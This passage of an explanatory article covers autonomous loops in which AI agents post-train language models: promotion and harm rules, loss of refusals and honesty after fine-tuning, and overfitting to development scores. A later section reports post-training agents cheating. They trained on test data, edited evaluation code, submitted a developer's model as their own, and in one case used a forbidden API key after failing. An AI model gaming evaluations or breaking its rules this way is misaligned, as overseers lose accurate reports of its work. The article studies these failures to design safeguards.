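# Autonomous post-training loops: how they come to adopt harmful model updates, and the checks meant to stop them

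## What an autonomous post-training loop does

An autonomous post-training loop is a software system in which AI agents repeatedly retrain a language model and decide after each attempt whether the new version should replace the old one. The agents are language models that can write code, search the web and launch training jobs. People set the goal and the budget. The agents propose a change to the training, carry it out, score the result and start again from the model they kept. Published work on these loops dates mostly from 2025 and 2026, and the best-documented systems train small models, with roughly two to four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights).

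### Training methods, scores and data

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Post-training is all the training after that, done to add or change skills and behaviour. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) credits post-training with major gains in safety, instruction following, tool use and reasoning.

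Most post-training uses one of two methods, or both in turn. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights so that those answers become more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more probable. A common variant is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm measures how far each answer's reward *r* lies above or below the group's average reward *m*, in units of the group's standard deviation *s*:

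$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive *A* and lowers it for the others. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

Either method can train all the weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to *W*. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 128,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million. Engineers can store the adapter separately, weaken it by a scaling factor, or remove it.

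A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as competition mathematics problems with known answers. Loops need three separate datasets. Training data are used to update the weights. Development data, also called validation data, are used to compute the scores that guide the agents' search. The agents cannot access held-out data until the search is over. Held-out data are needed because an agent that tries many models and keeps the top scorer partly selects for luck, so the winner's development score tends to overstate its ability.

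### One round from start to finish

*ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that adapts a model to one benchmark at a time. The loop starts each round by running its current model, called the parent, on the development data. It collects the parent's overall score, subtask scores and individual answers. An agent then looks for weaknesses, using the subtask scores to judge how widespread each one is and the failed answers to see how the model goes wrong. The agent must pick the one problem that it judges lowers the target metric most, which is the score the update is meant to raise. Yao and colleagues imposed this restriction after noticing that an agent given several problems tends to work on the easy ones.

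The agent next chooses a method for treating the selected problem. It searches papers, code and datasets for several candidates, and records each one's source, reported gains, the conditions under which it applies and the steps needed to reproduce it. It also grades how hard each method is to reproduce on three levels, from easiest, where training data is ready-made, to hardest, where the procedure is complex or resources are incomplete. It adds methods left over from earlier rounds and methods from a library of those that have already worked. The agent then compares all the candidates in words, without a numerical formula, and selects one.

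The selected method becomes a recipe that specifies the data, training method and settings. Applying this recipe to the parent is the candidate update. Before the full run, the agent prepares a few real examples, checks their content and format, and trains briefly to confirm that the data load and the weights change. This checks that the code works but doesn't estimate the gain. Full training then produces a child, which the loop scores on the same development data and under the same conditions as its parent. If the score has gone up, the child can become the new parent, which is called promotion. Otherwise, the next attempt starts from the old parent again, which is called a rollback. The loop records the recipe and its result in both cases.

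Each run uses the equivalent of eight Nvidia H20 GPUs and ends after 24 hours or three rounds, whichever comes first. The 24 hours include research time and failed attempts. Yao and colleagues ran the loop twice on each of 11 benchmarks, starting every run from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They held out about 85% of each benchmark and used the other 15% for development. The mean gain on the held-out data was 18.29 percentage points for the base version of the model and 11.97 points for the developer's post-trained version. Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same underlying model, budget and tools as the loop but no prescribed procedure, gained 6.85 and 3.93 points, respectively.

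These averages cover widely varying results. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the base version rose from 19.64% to 61.60%. Its 4 pp gain on the AIME mathematics contest represents two more correct answers across two runs of 25 questions, and the development data for that contest had only five questions. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the already post-trained version fell from 49.78% to 47.77% after three unsuccessful attempts in the recorded run. The loop still delivered the worse model because it cannot select the original as its final model. All these results are for the target benchmarks, and Yao and colleagues did not systematically measure how specialization affected the model's other abilities.

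They also tested which parts of the procedure matter by replacing one part at a time with a looser alternative on five benchmarks. The full procedure gained 12.23 pp on these benchmarks, but only 2.50 pp without the required checks before full training. In one run without those checks, on MMLU-Pro, the agent trained on 215,000 examples without checking that their answers were complete. The variant's average on that benchmark ended about 6 pp below the starting model. The records do not prove that the incomplete answers caused the fall. Still, unchecked data could explain at least some harmful updates much more simply than a bad research idea would.

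### Three decisions, and what one promotion changes

Every round of the loop involves three decisions: which candidate update gets training budget, which child becomes the next parent, and which past results guide the next proposal.

The agent has to commit the training budget before it has any score for the candidate. In ImproveAnyTask, it relies on gains that other researchers reported for other models and on its own judgment of whether those gains will carry over. With three rounds in a day, one poor choice uses up a third of the run.

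After training and scoring a child model, the loop chooses the next parent, and it usually keeps the old one. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop with fixed interfaces for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. In its analysis, the agent sent a trained model to evaluation 111 times and retained 7 improvements, a yield of 6.3%. Most of the children that reach a promotion rule therefore deserve rejection, and wrongly accepting even a modest share of them can produce about as many false improvements as real ones.

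The loop also uses past results to choose new experiments. When Yu and colleagues removed the interface for record-keeping and planning, the overall score for one of their target models fell from 32.6 to 24.1. The agent also completed only 30 attempts, compared with 111 before, so the drop reflects both worse choices and less searching. *TrainExplorer* (2026) addresses two weaknesses of earlier systems, whose agents tend to stay with their first training strategy and often change several things at once. If an agent changes the data and the training settings in the same experiment, there is no way to tell which change improved the score. TrainExplorer's loop picks an earlier training pipeline, changes only one component, and stores the difference in scores as a lesson for later proposals. On the smallest of its target models, removing this one-change-at-a-time design lowered the overall score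 from 37.77 to 34.22.

A longer run by Yao and colleagues shows how the decisions interact. They gave ImproveAnyTask 100 hours on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits and required keywords. The loop trained eight child models, C1 to C8. In the diagram, each arrow leads from a parent to the child trained from it, and the percentages are held-out scores.

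```
Base (66.66%) → C1 → C2 (74.50%) → C3 (74.72%) → C4 (lower: discarded)

|

└→ C5 → C6 → C7 (85.18%) → C8 (83.00%)
```

To train C4, the agent replaced most of a broad mixture of 69,900 examples with a narrower set aimed at specific errors, and accuracy fell. For C5, it returned to C3 as the parent model, kept the whole mixture, and added about 23,750 targeted examples. A loop can therefore discard a model and still use its results to choose the next training recipe.

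Suppose the loop had promoted C4 by mistake. C5 would then have started from C4's weights, and the agent would have diagnosed C4's errors and chosen its next method based on them. Each child only has to beat its own parent, so a model worse than C3 could have been promoted for improving on C4. All later rounds would have inherited these changes, whether or not anyone noticed the original mistake.

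C3 beat C2 by only one prompt out of 459 on the held-out data, yet every later model in the run descends from C3. The loop could not see the held-out result and based its decision to adopt C3 on its own 82 development prompts.

### How far such loops have come

Taro Yano, Yoichi Ishibashi and Masafumi Oyamada presented an early example, LaMDAgent, in 2025. According to Yao and colleagues, it searches over whole post-training pipelines, while much of the earlier automation handled single components such as data selection or training settings.

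PostTrainBench, built by Rank and colleagues, has been the common benchmark for these loops since March 2026. It gives an agent a base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. The agent can try as many approaches as time allows, then submits one trained model. The full test pairs four base models with seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science questions, programming, tool use, writing and health advice. If a language model acting as judge detects cheating in a run, that run receives the untrained model's score.

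The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is the inverse of the score gap between the base models and their developers' post-trained versions, so a benchmark counts for more when professional post-training improves scores less. A point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly.

| Who did the post-training | Agent's underlying model | Overall score |
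|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | none | 7.5 |
| Claude Code, best agent in March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| *TrainExplorer* | GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| The models' own developers | none | 51.1 |

The first two rows and the last come from Rank and colleagues, and the others come from the comparison in *TrainExplorer*, published in November 2026. The gap between 7.5 and 23.2 overstates what the March agents had achieved, because base models often fail only by not answering in the expected format. A few worked examples in the prompt raised their score to 18.1 without any training. The newer scores are well above that level. The procedure around an agent can also make a large difference, since Claude Code and *TrainExplorer* differ by more than seven points with the same underlying model.

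On narrow targets, the agents' models already outscore the developers' official ones. *TrainExplorer* reached 92% on BFCL, against 85% for the official models. Rank and colleagues warn against reading too much into such cases, because developers train one model for many purposes, while an agent in this test trains for a single benchmark.

A loop can achieve more if its agent is trained for the job, or if more agents work for longer. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the model GLM-5.3 on records of 350 earlier post-training experiments, which raised its score on six PostTrainBench tasks from 36.56 to 48.24. The table omits this result because the scores there cover seven tasks. *PostTrainBench* allows one agent ten hours, while *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 that worked as a team for 104 hours on one small model. Their only instruction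 was to raise the model's development score as high as possible.

In AI laboratories, agents do part of this work alongside human researchers. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeed unaided in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35% of tasks that involve launching them.

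## Defining a harmful update before the loop starts

Before a loop can reject a harmful update, someone has to define harm by deciding which tests count, what gain is worth having, and how much loss on other abilities is acceptable. They have to do this before the first result arrives, because a person or an agent could justify almost any update by choosing the definition afterwards.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) gives a reason to write the definition before training. It studies updates that should change a model's answers on one kind of input, such as medical questions, and nowhere else. Every changed answer outside that declared region counts as leakage. A developer who declared the region after training could draw it around the inputs whose answers had changed, and every update would then have zero leakage. Usama and Qadir therefore require the developer to publish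 a hash of the region's definition before training. The hash is a short code computed from the definition, and it stops matching if anyone edits the definition. The developer must also report how much traffic the region covers, because a region containing every input would have zero leakage too.

Some regulators already let developers declare changes in advance. The EU AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the first assessment specified them, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers specify future modifications in a plan. Setting the rule in advance also matters in a loop because the loop produces many scores for each child model, and without a fixed rule an agent can usually find one that went up.

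### Three labels for an update

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Reuse*, write the definition as a rule that a program can apply. (Their system, BCIT, decides from records of past updates which candidates deserve full training.) Let *m* be the parent, *m*⁺ the fully trained child, and *M* a fixed list of test scores. The effect of the update is a list of score changes:

$$\Delta = M(m^{+}) - M(m)$$

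One entry, Δ_tar, is the change in the target metric. The others, Δ_r, are the changes in the retention metrics, which cover abilities the update must not damage. The rule also uses κ, the minimum target gain; ε_r, the permitted loss on each retention metric *r*; and *F*, which is 1 if the run failed outright and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{harmful} & \text{if } \Delta_{\text{tar}} < 0, \text{ or any } \Delta_r < -\varepsilon_r, \text{ or } F = 1 \\ \text{beneficial} & \text{if } \Delta_{\text{tar}} \ge \kappa, \text{ every } \Delta_r \ge -\varepsilon_r, \text{ and } F = 0 \\ \text{neutral} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

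Li and colleagues set κ at 1 pp. Their only retention benchmark is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. They measure both the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction and the share of individual instructions it followed. At the end of a run, neither score may be more than 2 pp below the starting model's. The examples here also use 2 pp as the limit for a single update. A missing prediction or an unusable checkpoint counts as an outright failure and is not averaged in as a zero.

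The first update in this table is invented. The other two are real.

| Update | Target | IFEval, prompts | IFEval, instructions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented database-query update | +1.50 pp | −0.70 pp | −0.40 pp | beneficial |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards working database queries | +0.75 pp | +1.11 pp | +0.36 pp | neutral |
| Repair of step-by-step reasoning on finance questions | −0.89 pp | +8.13 pp | +7.91 pp | harmful |

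The invented update loses a little on both retention scores but stays within the limit. The second improves everything, though its target gain falls short of 1 pp. The third deserves its label because the loop proposed it as a finance update and it made the model worse at finance, even though it improved instruction following. If the loop's owner wants better instruction following, a separate update should target it, with finance among the retention metrics.

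The published labels don't always follow the written rule. In a second set of 24 updates, Li and colleagues label six as neutral. Three lowered the target score, by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.2 pp, which makes them harmful under the rule. The other three raised it by 3.4, 4.8 and 8.1 pp. An update that gains more than κ is harmful if it broke a limit or failed, and beneficial otherwise, so it can't be neutral. This matters to anyone relying on the paper's counts of harmful updates. A builder can avoid the problem by having code compute every label from the scores.

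### What 24 updates did to one model

The two real updates in the table come from a retrospective study in the same paper. Li and colleagues examined 24 updates to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Eight were aimed at answering finance questions (the TAT-QA benchmark), eight at writing SQL database queries (BIRD), and eight at calling software functions (BFCL). The researchers compared each update with a matched control that had the same parent, random seed, amount of data and budget. The reported effects are differences from that control, not from the parent, so the labels given to them here illustrate the rule and are not the paper's own.

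Of the 24 updates, 11 improved their target, three left it unchanged and ten lowered it. Only three of the 11 also improved both IFEval scores.

The largest gain on a target task came from standard supervised fine-tuning on SQL. The model answered 9 more of BIRD's 400 questions correctly (2.25 pp), but on IFEval it fully satisfied 123 fewer of the 541 prompts (22.7 pp) and followed 156 fewer of the 834 instructions (18.7 pp). The second-largest gain came from a function-calling update trained on randomly sampled examples. The updated model got 6 more of 444 function calls right (1.35 pp), but on IFEval it fully satisfied 60 fewer prompts (11.1 pp) and followed 68 fewer instructions (8.2 pp). Li and colleagues do not test why. One plausible cause is that extended training on queries or function calls teaches a model to answer in that form even when a user asks for something else.

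These two updates are also the only ones in the set that gained at least 1 pp on their target. A loop that kept every update with a higher target score would have kept 11 of the 24. Requiring a gain of at least 1 pp would have kept only the two most destructive updates, and adding the 2 pp retention limit would have rejected both. With a minimum gain of 0.5 pp and the same retention limit, three updates pass. Someone who chose the rule after seeing these results could therefore report 11 successes, three, two or none.

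The study covers one model with one seed, and Li and colleagues knew the outcomes before they analysed them. They use it to show that effects vary, not to compare ways of choosing updates.

The measures are also coarse. On a test of 400 questions, 1 pp is four answers. The SQL update in the table gained three answers, so one more would have turned it from neutral to beneficial. Four of the ten target losses were a single question each, and all four count as harmful under the written rule because it allows no tolerance on the target. A function-calling update lost 10 IFEval prompts, and losing one more would have broken the 2 pp limit. Chance can easily produce differences of this size. A small tolerance for target losses, fixed in advance like the other limits, would reduce the number of updates classed as harmful despite doing almost nothing.

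### Why an average hides harm

A simpler design would combine all the changes into one number. The three changes for the finance repair in the table average +5.05 pp, so a loop that promoted updates based on the average would have accepted this one even though it lowered the finance score. A plain average would have rejected the SQL update that lost 123 prompts, since its mean change is −13.06 pp. That update would pass only if the target carried roughly nine tenths of the weight.

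Averaging hides harm when something else improves enough to offset it. With weights *w*_tar and *w*_r, each point gained on the target offsets a loss of *w*_tar/*w*_r points on the retention metric, and no choice of positive weights prevents this. The problem grows with the number of tests. In an average of ten, gains of 1.2 points on nine outweigh a loss of 10 points on the tenth.

If each retention score has a separate limit, no gain elsewhere can make up for a breach. Li and colleagues call such a condition "non-compensable". The loop can still use an average to rank the updates that pass every limit.

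A limit on how much each child may lose against its parent does not cap the total loss over many promotions. If the limit is 2 percentage points, five promotions that each lose 1.9 points leave the model 9.5 points below where it started, without any step exceeding the limit. Measuring the loss against the starting model, as Li and colleagues do for whole runs, prevents this.

Even a single accuracy score is an average over questions. Usama and Qadir trained a Qwen model on medical questions and tested it on multiple-choice questions from other fields. Accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong (about 4.4% were corrected and 3.3% broken). Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another. Across the subject and policy updates they trained with LoRA, only 7% to 36% of the changed answers lay inside the declared region. A limit on net accuracy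 would have missed most of these changes. A builder who cares about particular answers, such as those on drug doses, needs a separate test for them or a limit on the share of answers that change.

### Damage that task benchmarks do not measure

None of the tests so far would detect that a model had stopped refusing to write malware. By 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when users intend no harm. *RefusalGuard* (2026) confirms this for LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two models became substantially less safe, though their safety dropped less than it did after training on harmful data.

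Work on self-evolving agents, which improve themselves through their own experience, comes closer to an autonomous loop. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding tasks, attempts them, and learns from whether the code runs correctly. No person supplies training examples, and the self-generated data contain nothing explicitly harmful. All four Qwen2.5 models in the study became less safe on every safety benchmark used. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) made the same comparison on models that had started with near-perfect refusal rates, training each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or with a GRPO-based method that uses self-generated mathematics problems. The table shows the results for the GRPO-based method.

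| Study | Model | Measure (higher is safer) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | safe responses to 400 harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | refusals of 160 requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | refusals of 520 harmful requests | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | refusals of 520 harmful requests | 98.65% | 75.38% |
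| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | refusals of 520 harmful requests | 96.22% | 72.13% |

The drop from 31.3% to 0.6% means that the model went from 50 refusals to one. This figure measures willingness but is weak evidence of how dangerous the code was, because a model that replies with useless code has also stopped refusing. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the models lost 15 to 20 points within the first 200 steps while their task scores rose, so a loop that checked only task scores would have promoted them.

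Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, a system that operates a computer and trains on tasks built around its own failures. Its rate of unsafe actions on 140 test cases rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Totals in safety tests also mix improvements with losses. In this case, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in cases involving CAPTCHA tests.

*SEABench* (2026) criticises this line of work for comparing agents before and after self-evolution without tracing failures to particular events, so chance or other causes could explain the differences. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly controls for other causes in agents that learn by storing notes and leave their weights unchanged. The agents collected experience from harmless web tasks only, and were then tested on how often they carried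 out harmful ones. On the BrowserART benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the notes were replaced with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the content of the notes caused nearly all of the rise. The notes describe how to finish tasks but never when to decline one. Training that rewards only finished tasks may well push weights in the same direction, though this experiment does not test that.

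### Narrow training data and honesty

A loop's agent may also use flawed training data without knowing it is flawed. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

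Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. They found that the misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, and concluded that stopping earlier can avoid it. In a medical version of the experiment, early stopping prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. This suggests scoring safety at several checkpoints during training, since the last one may be the least safe.

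Training on good data can also make a model less honest. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all with answers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess could earn a reward but "I don't know" could not. After training, none of the models declined to answer more than 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, and two never declined.

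Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for declining them. Three of the models now declined 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, declined only 4%. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by 3 to 10 points on the 40 problems from one competition.

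Such damage may be shallow. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) examines models that had begun to invent answers after supervised fine-tuning. Their internal activity still differed between questions they could answer and ones they could not, and honesty recovered substantially after about 60 training updates. Safety recovered less fully when Shao and colleagues tried to repair a 7B model. Self-training had reduced its number of safe responses, out of 400, by 18, and a short round of safety training raised it by 13.

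### Safety as a set of retention limits

The harm rule can include refusal and honesty scores like any other retention metric, each with its own ε. Combining them into one safety score would bring back the averaging problem. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content, with about 400 test items each. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers often differed in which behaviours had changed. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the profile of any single fine-tuned model is uncertain.

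For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on the same prompts with good answers, and those controls showed almost no misalignment. This seems to conflict with the findings that harmless training weakens refusals. The experiments differ in method, length of training and what they measure, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. When designing a loop, it is safer to assume that any update can reduce refusals.

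The definition needs to state how the metric treats refusals. EMERGE counts refusing a dangerous request as a good response and keeps it in the total. Refusing a factual question leaves no answer to check, so the benchmark excludes the refusal from the misalignment rate and reports the refusal rate separately. Without the refusal rate, a model that refused nearly everything could look honest and safe.

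Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, therefore also needs a limit. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made their agents safer but also made them turn down harmless tasks. Liu and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to preserve refusals during training. Adding a safety score to the reward slowed the loss of refusals but reduced the gain in ability. Penalising changes to the small set of internal features that drive refusal kept refusal rates above 95% with almost no loss of ability, but the models could reject up to 18% of ordinary requests. The paper gives two strengths for this penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes the result hard to reproduce. Even with such a penalty, the loop has to measure how often the child refuses both harmful and harmless requests.

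A larger test allows a finer safety limit. On the 160 requests for malicious code, a limit of 1 pp allows one lost refusal. On the 520 harmful requests that Liu and colleagues used, it allows five. Whether a better SQL model justifies answering five more harmful requests depends on what those requests ask for, and the loop's owner has to decide that before the loop produces a better model that they might have to reject.

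## When the score stops measuring what is wanted

A harm rule protects a model only while the scores it relies on still measure the intended abilities. The development score is the most likely to stop doing so, because a loop runs many experiments and keeps whatever changes raise it. A change can raise the score by improving the model, but also by merely fitting it to one test or training it on that test's answers.

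### How selection comes to favour the score alone

The change in a development score has two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{dev}} = \Delta_{\text{real}} + \Delta_{\text{test}}$$

Δ_real is the improvement that would also appear on new questions of the kind the loop's owner cares about. Δ_test is the rest, which appears only on the development test. The loop measures only their sum, so it cannot separate the two.

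Early in a run, most of the score gain is usually real. Teaching a base model the expected answer format can add tens of points, and few tricks specific to one test add as much. Once the agent has made the easy improvements, the remaining real ones are smaller and take more work. If one late candidate adds 1 real point and another adds 3 points by matching the test's typical phrasing, the loop promotes the second. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent that writes training data to fix failed answers will produce both kinds of gain.

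Training on the test's own questions or answers, known as contamination, raises the score the most for the least work. Its advantage over legitimate methods is greatest when those methods have stopped raising the score.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows that a loop can overfit to a benchmark without access to its questions. The paper's agents, built at Anthropic, train small models to behave more safely. One team of agents optimised for a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model has to process. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On a second prompt-injection benchmark the same method closed 2.0% of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 11.9%.

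The same study gives some evidence that real gains come first. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for two safety problems by development score and tested four from each ranking with Petri. In Petri, one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the result from 1 (safe) to 10. For prompt injection, a method from the middle of the ranking lowered the rating from 8.7 before training to 2.5, and the top method lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the top method did no better than the middle one. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top therefore added little outside the development tests, although eight methods are too few to show whether the real gains had stopped or only slowed.

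### A 30B model whose two scores parted

The clearest published case comes from Amazon. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public competition, the NVIDIA Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge. Competitors trained a LoRA adapter to make the model better at puzzles with hidden rules. *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), by the team that finished seventh, describes one type of puzzle. The model sees several pairs of eight-digit binary numbers and has to work out the rule that turns the first number of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new number. Other puzzles involve equations.

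The Amazon loop ran for four rounds over several weeks. Each round used eight identical agents, called workers, that could edit data and code, launch training and score the results. One worker repeated the baseline to measure noise, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. Every worker started from the same base model and code rather than from an earlier winner. After each round, a collector agent compiled the results, and a meta agent rewrote the search policy, the instructions for the next round's workers.

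| Round | Main activity | Development score | Public leaderboard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 1 | Training schedule, optimiser, adapter size | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Combining the improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Raising the weakest development scores | 0.93 | 0.85 | +0.08 |
| 4 | Rebalancing the data for the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 | +0.03 |

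Over the first two rounds, the development score rose by 5 points and the leaderboard score by 4. In round 3, the development score rose by 9 points and the leaderboard score by 1. The workers had concentrated on equations, the weakest domain, and raised its development score from about 0.65, where it had long been stuck, to as much as 0.82. Even a 17-point rise in equations could account for the 9-point gain only if more than half of the development questions were about equations. Otherwise, development scores in other domains must also have risen without improving the leaderboard score much.

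A further trial reduced the weight of equations in training. The equation score fell, but the leaderboard score did not get worse. Earlier gains in the equation score had not improved the leaderboard score either, so equations were not limiting it, although they had looked like the bottleneck.

Shi and colleagues do not explain why the equation gains failed to transfer. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the loop's feedback comes from the same distribution as its objective. If so, a gain of 17 points should have carried over unless the training had fitted the development questions. The other possibility is that the two sets of puzzles differed after all. A builder needs to know which happened, because a mismatched development set needs replacing, while fitting to the questions points to a problem in the training data or in how often the loop uses the score.

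The new policy for round 4 was to try changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score. Workers rebalanced domains that took up too much of the training data and chose checkpoints by a reweighted score. The development score fell by 4 points and the leaderboard score rose by 1. A loop that promoted models on the development score alone would have rejected round 4's model and kept round 3's.

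The 1-point rise in round 4 is weak evidence that the new policy worked. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, an account of the finished competition, warns that scores can move by a few points across repeated submissions. Noise of that size could explain the whole rise, but not the 8-point gap that opened in round 3.

### What the loop found and what its instructions already said

Shi and colleagues present the reversal as a discovery by the loop, which in their words "changed what counted as evidence", but their description of the system weakens much of this claim. The meta agent works under fixed instructions that it cannot edit. It must treat the leaderboard as authoritative and the gap between the two scores as a signal for calibration. It must also try a different kind of change if the leaderboard score stalls for two rounds. The collector fetches the leaderboard after every round,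 and its report has a permanent section for comparing the two scores.

People had therefore made the loop check for disagreement between the scores, and had decided which score to trust before round 3 returned 0.93 and 0.85. The agents did identify the misleading domain and choose the changes for round 4, and Shi and colleagues report no human intervention between the initial set-up and the final submission. This diagnostic work is useful, but it does not show that a loop with only a development score would detect that the score had become misleading.

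One could test the stronger claim by repeating the campaign without the rule about the leaderboard. There was only one campaign, and *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, A-EVO Lab's own web page for the project, calls the result a "single un-replicated discovery".

The paper also calls the final 0.86 a held-out score. The loop had used that leaderboard to guide its changes every round, so the final score was partly a second development score. On 1 June 2026 the model stood eighth of about 4,000 entries on the public leaderboard, one point behind the leader. The competition decided its final ranking on a separate private leaderboard. Shi and colleagues give no private score, and NVIDIA does not mention A-Evolve in its account, which credits the top three places to the teams re, vli and YS-L. Positions changed between the two boards, and one competitor was second on the public board but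 sixth on the private one.

### Cheating by post-training agents

Cheating is well documented in PostTrainBench, though no one has accused the Amazon loop of it. Each PostTrainBench agent receives an evaluation script to test its model during the run. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, points out that this script uses the same test set that determines the agent's final result. Even an honest agent can therefore use its scores on those questions to guide its work, so PostTrainBench scores may overstate how well the models would do on new questions.

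The written rules forbid training on test data, editing the script and submitting any model not trained from the assigned base. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions after one early agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its score and another downloaded the developer's post-trained model instead of training its own. They also added the judge, which checks each run's code for forbidden data and models.

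In a later batch of runs, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. The flagged agents had done one of four things:

- loaded the test data and trained on it directly, in one case repeating it ten times
- copied test questions into scripts that presented them as invented examples
- studied which test questions the model failed and written training data to match
- used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the test

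The agent in ImproveAnyTask writes data to match failed development questions. This is legitimate, but it would be cheating if the same questions also decided the final score. Using a contaminated public dataset can be an honest mistake. GPT-5.1 Codex Max may have made a similar one when it repeatedly trained on a part of the BFCL function-calling benchmark that is labelled "train" but holds the evaluation questions. Such mistakes inflate a score just as deliberate cheating does, so the loop has to catch both.

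Some agents broke the rules after their own attempts had failed. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's post-trained model after its own attempts had produced only garbage. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an API key to a commercial language model for grading answers, and early in one run it noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. After several hours and failed attempts, it used the key for that anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

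Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, or 14%. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their data support this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored second highest and had no flags. Kimi K2.5, a much weaker agent, cheated on four benchmarks in 28 runs, a rate at least as high as Opus's. The judge can also miss cheating or flag runs that didn't cheat, and it is instructed to count unclear overlap between training and test data as forbidden.

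### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues designed their loop with such cheating in mind. They ran it separately on ten safety problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

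Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. For benchmark *b*, the loop computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

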